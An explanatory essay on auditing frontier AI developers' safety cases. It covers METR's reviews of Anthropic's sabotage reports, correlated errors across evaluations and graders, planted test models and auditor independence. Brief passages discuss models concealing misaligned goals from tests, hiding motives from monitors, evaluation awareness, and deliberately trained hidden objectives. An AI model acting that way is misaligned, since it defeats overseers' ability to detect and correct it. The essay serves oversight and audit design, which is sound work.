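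The last of these doubts has some published support. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This is enough to require the developer to defend its assumption, although one case with explosives does not show that a novice could produce a virus.

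*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic was overconfident that evaluation awareness had not affected its tests. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the published version listed three significant and nine minor issues.

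One of METR's questions exposed a factual error. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on. Anthropic replied that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives from monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

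METR also wanted to put the checklist's questions to employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact others, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very small sample, but the method takes little effort, and an auditor could use it more widely.

By March 2026 METR's doubts had grown. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it marked itself "Uncertain" about the claim that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had seen misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed, and thought there might be more. It also objected that Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour would have counted against its conclusion.

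METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about an ability that users would notice, such as automating a scientist's job, but much weaker evidence about whether a model misbehaves rarely or waits for an opportunity. An auditor who has to decide before release, when the overseer most needs an answer, would not have this evidence.

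### Stating a conclusion that can expire

The auditor's conclusion should name the model, the version of the safety case and the work done. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report because Anthropic was still changing it. For the cyberattack exercise, a suitable conclusion might read:

> The auditor reran 20 evaluations of model version 4.2 in November, and 19 results agreed with the firm's. In the other evaluation, the model's attack succeeded in 28% of attempts, above both the 12% the firm reported and the danger threshold of 20%. This result does not support the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. The auditor did not examine models that only the firm's staff use.

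Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A new tool, a larger computing budget, a change of filter or a fault in a shared input could each make a finding lapse. So could a change in who uses the model. METR advised Anthropic to state explicitly that its sabotage assessment assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. If another developer started doing so, Anthropic would have to reconsider the assessment even though the model hadn't changed.

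Some assumptions turn out to have been false from the start. According to rud.is, after Anthropic found the gap in its filters, it retrospectively raised its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low". An overseer would need a way to notify everyone who relied on the earlier conclusion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

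Brundage and colleagues assign each audit one of four levels so that readers know how much to rely on it. Each level includes the access granted at lower levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main checks | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; a little internal information | The auditor's own tests of dangerous abilities | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment |
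| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, test logs, safety cases and interviews with staff | Reruns of sampled evaluations; a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Everything inside the models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Continuous monitoring; a full account of the computing power used | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion; weaknesses common to the industry |
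| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and short-notice inspections | Separate checks by several teams with no shared dependencies | Wholly new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more.

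METR's pilot review does not fit neatly into either level. METR had internal documents and an interview, which are typical of level 2. But it mostly had to accept Anthropic's answers and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model.

At the two lower levels, an auditor can find carelessness, but a developer that means to deceive still controls what the auditor sees. It can leave an unfavourable test off the list the auditor samples from, and random sampling will not find it. At level 3, the auditor looks for traces that are hard to remove. If a developer's chips did more work in a month than its declared training runs and services account for, the auditor can demand an explanation. This works only if the measurements are genuine, so at level 4 the auditor also tests the hardware and monitoring systems.

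The entry in the third row matters more for shared evaluation tools. Even with complete access to one company for years, an auditor could miss a weakness that every company has. This can happen even when the company and the auditor are honest, because both may trust the same bad test.

### When a rerun repeats the fault

One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for level 2 begins, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". An auditor could truthfully write this about the earlier biology test, even though its faulty grader put the score at 48% instead of 60%.

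This is a serious limit because developers rely heavily on standard tests. Epoch AI analysed developers' published descriptions of their models and found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common ones were publicly described. The auditor needs at least one other method of testing the same claim.

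| Method | Faults it could reveal | Faults it could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same test | Misreporting or weak elicitation | Bad questions, a biased grader or a wrong idea of what holds novices back |
| New questions, marked by people | Bad questions or a biased grader | A wrong idea of what holds novices back |
| Trial in which novices do a harmless laboratory task with or without the model | A wrong idea of what holds novices back | A harmless task that is unlike making a weapon |

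A different method can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose the benchmark wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models because of built-in faults. Rerunning it leaves that figure at 20%. If the auditor also ran a trial that wrongly clears 30% of dangerous models, the chance that both methods would clear a dangerous model would be 6%, provided their errors were unrelated.

Trials with people are slow, however, and often inconclusive. If ten of 40 novices completed the task with the model's help and four of 40 completed it without, the gap would look large, but p would be about 0.08, so the auditor could not rule out chance. The developer could not cite the trial as proof that its model was harmless, either.

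Experts can also review the underlying data. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, reviewed the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic Risk Report as a pilot. Its account describes a review in which outsiders examine the non-public data behind the developer's decision, question the developer, and reach public conclusions. Biologists with that access could notice a badly chosen task or an implausible expert judgement, but they probably could not have noticed the missing filters, because Anthropic had not noticed them.

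SecureBio also assesses models directly before release, and names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a recent example. It also supplies a shared input, the Virology Capabilities Test, which is among the common benchmarks that Epoch AI lists. If a safety case relied on that test, someone else would have to examine it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They turned off some of the outer safeguards and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. As a result, they made few false statements but were considerably less useful.

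Each company thus had its models examined with tests it had not designed, which is more informative than having its own tests rerun. But the exchange was much narrower than an audit. Neither company checked the other's reported scores or a safety case, and OpenAI cautioned that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons unfair. Both companies also relied heavily on artificial scenarios, so a model that recognised one company's tests could have recognised the other's.

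## What agreement between several safety cases proves

Suppose five developers file safety cases for models of similar ability, and auditors confirm that each developer reported its results honestly. All five conclude that their models cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Five results are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how many mistakes the developers could share.

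### Counting independent results

When scores contain unrelated errors, some are too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels part of the error. An error that every score shares does not cancel. The effective number of independent results allows for this:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of results and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If each result has an error variance of σ², the average of n correlated results has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The formula comes from setting this equal to σ² ÷ n_eff, the variance of an average of n_eff unrelated results.

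With a ρ of 0.6, five results count as about 1.5 independent ones (n_eff = 5 ÷ 3.4). If each score could be wrong by seven points either way, the average of five independent scores could be wrong by about three points, but the average of these five could be wrong by nearly six. At the same ρ, results from twenty firms would count as only 1.6, and results from any number of firms could not count as more than 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.7. Cutting ρ to 0.2 would help more than adding firms, because the original five results would then count as 2.8.

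The formula assumes all the results have errors of similar size. An overseer also can't work out ρ from the five reported scores, because the scores agree closely whether the tests are accurate or share a large error. Estimating ρ requires questions or models for which somebody already knows the right result.

### When every case is wrong at once

A safety case usually ends in a yes or no, so the overseer also needs the chance that all five firms wrongly call a dangerous model safe. Nuclear engineers do a similar calculation for backup pumps. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which the NRC's handbook for risk analysts writes as:

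Qₜ = (1 − β)Qₜ + βQₜ

Qₜ is the chance that one pump fails. The first term covers failures of that pump alone, and the second covers a common cause that stops every pump in the group. β (beta) is therefore the share of Qₜ that comes from the common cause.

Suppose five safety cases each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and a fifth of that chance comes from an input they all share. The chance that the shared input makes all five wrong is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The chance that all five go wrong for separate reasons is 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, so the total is still about 1%. If all the errors were independent, the total would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

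| Favourable cases | Chance that all are wrong, independent errors | Chance that all are wrong, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

The second case helps a good deal, but the next three add almost nothing. Even if β were only 0.05, all five would be wrong together 0.25% of the time, about 8,000 times as often as if they were independent. An overseer can therefore reject the figure that assumes independence without knowing β precisely.

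An overseer can use the same numbers to estimate how much agreement should reduce its concern. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that models of this generation are dangerous, and assumes that a safe model always gets a favourable case. One favourable case reduces the probability of danger to about 5%, and four more reduce it to about 1%. If the errors were independent, five favourable cases would reduce it to about 3 in 10 million, and an overseer who believed that figure might reasonably stop looking for faults.

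The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every member of the group, so it leaves out a grader that only three of the five firms use. It also assumes that all the cases are equally likely to be wrong and that their remaining errors are unrelated. According to the NRC's handbook, nuclear plants' risk analyses have mostly moved to a more detailed model, but the beta-factor model can still help when analysts have little information about common causes. In 2026, analysts have little information about the common causes of errors in AI evaluations.

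### Estimating β for AI evaluations

Nuclear analysts estimate these probabilities from recorded failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses US reactor data from 2006 to 2020. An AI overseer could keep a similar record of evaluation faults. In an invented example, it has recorded 50 faults that led to a wrong conclusion. Forty affected one firm, six affected two, and four affected all five. These faults produced 72 wrong conclusions, 20 of them from the faults that affected all five firms, so β is 20 ÷ 72, or about 0.28. The estimate will be too low if shared faults are harder to notice, which is likely because they do not make the firms disagree.

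No AI overseer has such a record yet, and even the nuclear record has little data in places. Ma and Kvarfordt count only five US plants with two or more turbine-driven pumps in the system that supplies emergency water to the steam generators. In 15 years those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure. The resulting estimates are almost the same as the general assumptions the analysts started with.

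Even without data, the overseer can set limits on β. Suppose an input audit finds a 2% chance that a shared grader is bad enough to reverse all five conclusions. The chance that all five cases are wrong is then at least 2%, and it cannot be more than 5%, the chance that any given case is wrong. Dividing both limits by 5% puts β between 0.4 and 1, which is precise enough to show that the agreement adds little.

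Analysts must also decide which items belong in the same group. American nuclear standards list service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors to consider, but according to the NRC's handbook, no guidance explains how to weigh them. The handbook describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps were supposed to protect against each other's weaknesses, but both had faulty packing, the material that seals the shaft. Two AI graders from different companies could similarly share a hidden part if both were trained on the same text.

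### Programs written separately

People who work separately on the same problem can make the same mistakes even when they share no inputs. Software engineers studied this in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method was expensive, but language models can now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments.

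The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all had the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on another million tests and checked the results against a program they had already tested heavily.

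Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, only about 126 tests would be expected to have shared failures.

Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes, and the programs with common faults came from both universities. A register of shared inputs would not have helped anyone predict these shared faults.

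Diversity still helped, because no more than eight of the 27 programs failed any one test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. A vote of three would have been less safe, because two programs with the same fault could outvote the third. An oversight body with five safety cases is closer to a vote of three than to a vote of 27.

The experiment covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures. If the same is true of AI evaluations, five firms that use different software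 to test the same idea of what holds novices back may still overlook the same danger.

An overseer also could not prove by experiment that the five safety cases fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. To confirm a joint failure rate of at most 3 in 10 million, an overseer would need to observe about 10 million sets of five safety cases without a joint failure.

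### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI models often write test questions, grade answers and search transcripts, so an evaluation may depend on several models that seem to check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

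| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, expected by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a third of those answers would have matched by chance. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives 0.4. Neither figure measures how often both models are wrong, so neither is the ρ in the formula for independent results.

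Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but models from different developers could also make nearly identical ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models. An auditor who saw this in two graders should ask both companies where the models came from. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for developer and size.

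Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement, since two models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong if the key is wrong. Both leaderboards used questions from the MMLU family of tests, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in the original MMLU contained an error. Wrong keys could also explain some of what *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found in MMLU-Pro, a harder version, where all 37 models got 160 questions wrong and sometimes all chose the same answer. But faulty keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task with no answer key, and the models still tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

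Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers. This method counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marking model's own mistakes, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it counted their correct answers as wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. On a test of dangerous knowledge, marking with an older model in this way would make the newest and most capable models look safer than they are.

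*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied grading more directly. Nine models marked 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity with a version of kappa that also accounts for each model's confidence in each option. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the graders. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

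In one example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). A grader with a reference answer, like the one in the biological example, should be less prone to this bias, but it can still misjudge an answer with unexpected wording.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the errors became more alike as the models improved. They could not establish why. These models were much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a safety evaluation, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the trend gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

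A later test supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because the vote includes weaker models and nobody knows in advance which model will be best. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. An overseer who replaced one AI grader with a panel of 15 should expect much less improvement than that.

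### When a second line of evidence adds little

A single firm can also try to strengthen its case with two lines of evidence, such as a benchmark and a trial with human novices. Safety engineers call this a two-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), analysed an idealised case that combined statistical testing of a safety system with verification of its software. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt about the claim to a third.

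How much a second argument adds depends on why each argument might be wrong. Suppose each one alone leaves a 5% chance that the claim is false. If the reasons are unrelated, the two together leave a 0.25% chance. But if four of those five percentage points come from an assumption both arguments share, such as that novices fail at laboratory work and not at buying materials, the two together leave just over 4%. The second argument has then removed less than a fifth of the doubt, and a third with the same assumption would remove almost none of the rest.

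Even partial overlap between two evaluations makes their agreement weaker evidence. The earlier benchmark and novice trial, with error rates of 20% and 30%, would both clear a dangerous model 6% of the time if their errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, that rises to about 11.5%. The trial is still worth doing, but the firm should not multiply the two probabilities without showing that the errors are unrelated.

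Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg could reduce confidence even when its evidence was entirely favourable. A result can be so good that the most likely explanation is a broken test. For example, if a model never misbehaves in 10,000 difficult scenarios, the software that records misbehaviour may have failed. If the first leg depends on the same software, the perfect result casts doubt on that leg too. Littlewood and Wright did not say how often this happens with real systems. An auditor can address the problem by asking the firm to state, before the second test, what results would look suspiciously good.

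### Banks that assessed the same portfolios

Bank supervisors have long compared banks' own risk models. Large banks may use internal models to calculate how much capital they need, which makes it hard to tell whether a bank with a low requirement has safe assets or an optimistic model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, therefore asked banks to run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios.

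In a trading-risk exercise that the Basel Committee published in January 2013, 15 banks assessed the same set of invented positions. Their capital requirements for the most diversified portfolio ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Some of the gap came from national supervisors' rules and the rest from the banks' modelling choices.

A second exercise, published that July, compared 32 banks' estimates of the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly ranked the borrowers in the same order but disagreed about how risky each borrower was. Replacing each bank's figures with the median would have moved some banks' capital ratios up or down by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark. The change was less than one point for 22 of the 32 banks.

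The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs such comparisons every year. For trading risk, banks again model the same hypothetical instruments. The EBA ranks the banks by the risk they report and measures the spread between those a quarter and three-quarters of the way up. In its reports from the late 2010s, that measure averaged roughly 20% for banks' standard estimates of trading losses, meaning the higher of those two banks reported about one and a half times as much risk as the lower. Some extreme results came from banks that had misread the instructions, so the exercise also revealed simple mistakes.

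An overseer of AI developers could give each of them the same reference model to test with their own methods. Results in ordinary submissions can differ because the models differ or because the tests do, and sharing one model would remove the differences between models. If four firms reported that the reference model solved about 48% of the laboratory problems and a fifth reported 25%, the overseer would probably find that the fifth had made little effort to elicit the model's abilities.

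Comparing the results would not show whether 48% was right. Each firm's result is the true score plus the shared error plus the firm's own error. Subtracting one firm's result from another's removes the true score and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the firms' own errors. A faulty grader that lowered every result by 12 points would leave those differences unchanged. The Basel Committee's lending exercise had the same limit. Large, sound borrowers default so rarely that the Committee could not readily check the banks' estimates against outcomes, and the median estimate showed only what a typical bank believed.

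The firm whose result differs from the rest may be the only one that is right. If the model really solved 60% of the problems, a firm that used human markers would report about 60% while the four with the shared grader reported 48%. Under pressure to explain the difference, the careful firm might adopt the others' grader. EU banking law requires supervisors to investigate banks that diverge widely from their peers, but corrective action must not lead to preferred methods or cause "herd behaviour". An AI overseer should likewise ask both the majority and the outlier to defend their results.

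### Finding an error that every firm shares

The overseer can detect an error the firms share by comparing them with something outside the group. One option is a different method of testing, such as the trial with novices.

Another option is a planted test case, for which the overseer knows the right answer and the firms do not. For most tests, American medical laboratories receive five such samples three times a year, must treat them like patient samples, and need at least 80% correct to pass. But many schemes grade each laboratory against the average of others with the same equipment. If that equipment reads too high, all their results will be too high and they will all pass. The scheme reveals the problem only if the correct value comes from an independent reference method.

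For AI, the overseer could commission a model that hides a known ability unless given a password. A harmless ability that is hard to elicit could stand in for a dangerous one. If all five firms' testing procedures cleared this model, the overseer would have found a shared failure without waiting for an accident. A cheaper version is to add answers with known verdicts to the batches that graders mark.

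An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such exercises are practical. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not inspect the model's internals or training data, did not. An overseer could use the same method to learn which kinds of access an audit needs.

A few planted cases prove little by themselves. If a procedure catches all ten planted models, it could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. Planted abilities may also be easier to find than those a model acquires in ordinary training, and a firm that recognised a planted model might test it more carefully than usual. The overseer should therefore vary the cases and send some through the firms' normal testing without notice.

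Incidents in use are the remaining check, and banking again has the clearest precedent. Supervisors compare a bank's daily trading losses with a limit that, according to its model, they should exceed on only one day in 100, or two or three days a year. If the model is right, the chance of ten or more such days in a year is about 0.03%. In 2007 and 2008, losses at many large banks exceeded the limit far more often than predicted. Most of their models were based on data from several calm years. Comparing the banks with each other beforehand would not have exposed this weakness, because most of them shared it. In 2009 the Basel Committee required banks to estimate their losses for a period of severe stress as well.

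An AI overseer could look for the same pattern. If one developer has more incidents than its safety case predicted, the cause may be specific to that developer. If four developers have more incidents than predicted in the same month, the overseer should look first at the inputs they share. The overseer can't wait for catastrophic incidents, so each safety case should also predict something milder and more frequent, such as how often the model exceeds its permissions. Ordinary use could show within weeks that such a prediction was wrong.

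## Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

An auditor may discover that five developers share a faulty grader, which would be bad news for all of them. If those developers choose the auditor, pay the fee and control what the auditor may read and publish, they can suppress the finding without lying. The best evidence on how much such influence matters comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

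The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. Gujarat already licensed the auditors and limited how long each could serve the same plant.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules, and changed the rules for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010:

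- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so a plant could not withhold it.
- Engineers from a separate organisation repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but according to repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical difference between plants, mostly at the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its own audit rules.

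Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly where the plant was not its client. So the old system's main problem was the auditors' incentive, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones might not have fixed it for long. The treated plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random without repeat measurements might have achieved much less.

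The result may not carry over fully to AI. An engineer can check an auditor's chimney reading by repeating it in an afternoon, but two competent auditors can disagree about whether a model would hide its goals. An overseer could partly address this problem by scoring auditors on planted test cases. Gujarat's plants also had to give auditors access to the chimney. An AI auditor chosen at random and paid from a pool would still learn little if the developer decided which records to show.

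### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that graded them. If one agency would not give the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's graded about 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

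The agencies also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. A different payment system might not have corrected that mistake, so the downgrades alone do not show how much the fees distorted the grades.

Bond ratings in the 1970s give cleaner evidence. Moody's began charging companies for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only investors paid it, and raised them to about the same level once it began charging companies.

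Choosing among auditors can distort the outcome even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has an 80% chance of rejecting a flawed safety case, and their mistakes are independent. If an overseer picks one auditor at random, the flawed case will pass 20% of the time. If the developer can consult all three and publish the most favourable opinion, it will pass 49% of the time.

### Four ways to pay

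The party that pays the auditor often appoints it too, but the two roles can be separated. British financial regulators, for example, can appoint an outside reviewer directly and make the firm pay. The table shows the usual combinations.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The firm | Credit ratings, and Gujarat's old audits | The auditor fears losing the client |
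| The industry, through a levy | A fund or the overseer | A proposed AI assessment fund | Firms influence the fund through its board or budget |
| The government | The overseer | Experts appointed by the European Commission | Budget cuts or political pressure |
| Donors | The evaluator, if the firm agrees | METR | Donations stop, or the firm refuses entry |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a levy of 0.05% of each leading developer's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company by their estimate. The fund would select and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers set up.

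The Forum's involvement is a weakness, because a fund that depends on the developers to start it may have to accept their terms. A levy set by law would be harder to bargain over. Rotation alone is a modest safeguard, since Gujarat already had it when its auditors were reporting 7% instead of 59%.

An auditor funded by donations does not need fees from developers, but it can still depend on them for access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Any of them can decline to invite it back, and an evaluator whose work consists of studying unreleased models may find that prospect almost as worrying as losing a fee.

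Individual staff can also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people able to do this work may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. An assessor might also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for the least demanding auditor.

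The Gujarat evidence favours funding mandatory audits through a levy or public money and having the overseer appoint the auditor. If only three organisations are competent to assess biological risks, the overseer can draw lots among them. It should then have a second team repeat part of the work, because a fixed fee on its own pays a careless auditor as much as a careful one.

### Inspecting the auditors

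Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse exposed the failures of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The PCAOB is a non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It registers firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund most of this work, so the inspectors do not depend on the auditors for money.

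Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Developers could still hire their own auditors.

There is reasonable evidence that such inspections help. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors it could inspect with those it could not. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

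Inspection has not made company audits reliable, though. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed, and in 39% the following year. It chooses riskier audits to review, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The PCAOB's own staff have also been a weakness. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

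An AI equivalent could look for shared tools that no auditor has checked, a gap that individual auditors are badly placed to notice. If three auditors all accepted the same grader because each assumed the others had checked it, an inspector who read all three sets of working papers would see that none had.

### The case against a market in auditors

Fathom proposes a market in which the government would set safety standards and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl thinks the organisations would end up offering the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible, because a developer could always move to a less strict competitor.

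He doubts that fear of punishment would prevent this. He notes that FTX's accountants faced a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Enron's auditor lost its clients, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The rating agencies profited for years before they faced penalties. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, and both firms survived.

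Customers may not demand strict verification either. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because they could lose the building in a fire. But a company buying an AI model bears only a small part of the harm if somebody else uses the model to build a weapon, so the company may prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

According to Scholl, Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that separate verifiers would keep factual findings apart from political decisions. Supporters also expect competition to produce better tests, and the government could withdraw a poor verifier's licence. Brundage and colleagues add that governments may lack the expertise and capacity to do all the work. This is a fair point, although several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market.

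The strongest objection is to letting the developer choose the auditor, but private auditing doesn't require that. Scholl considers random assignment but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That doesn't follow if the overseer rewards accuracy. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors who could not compete for clients still had a financial reason to measure accurately. An overseer of AI audits could give more assignments to auditors who caught more planted faults, and fewer to those whose work failed a repeat check.

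Scholl's doubts about licences are harder to answer. If only four organisations can do the work, an overseer will hesitate to close one, as governments have with accounting firms. Smaller penalties, such as a one-year ban on auditing claims about biological weapons, would be easier to impose.

### What the evaluators of 2026 may see

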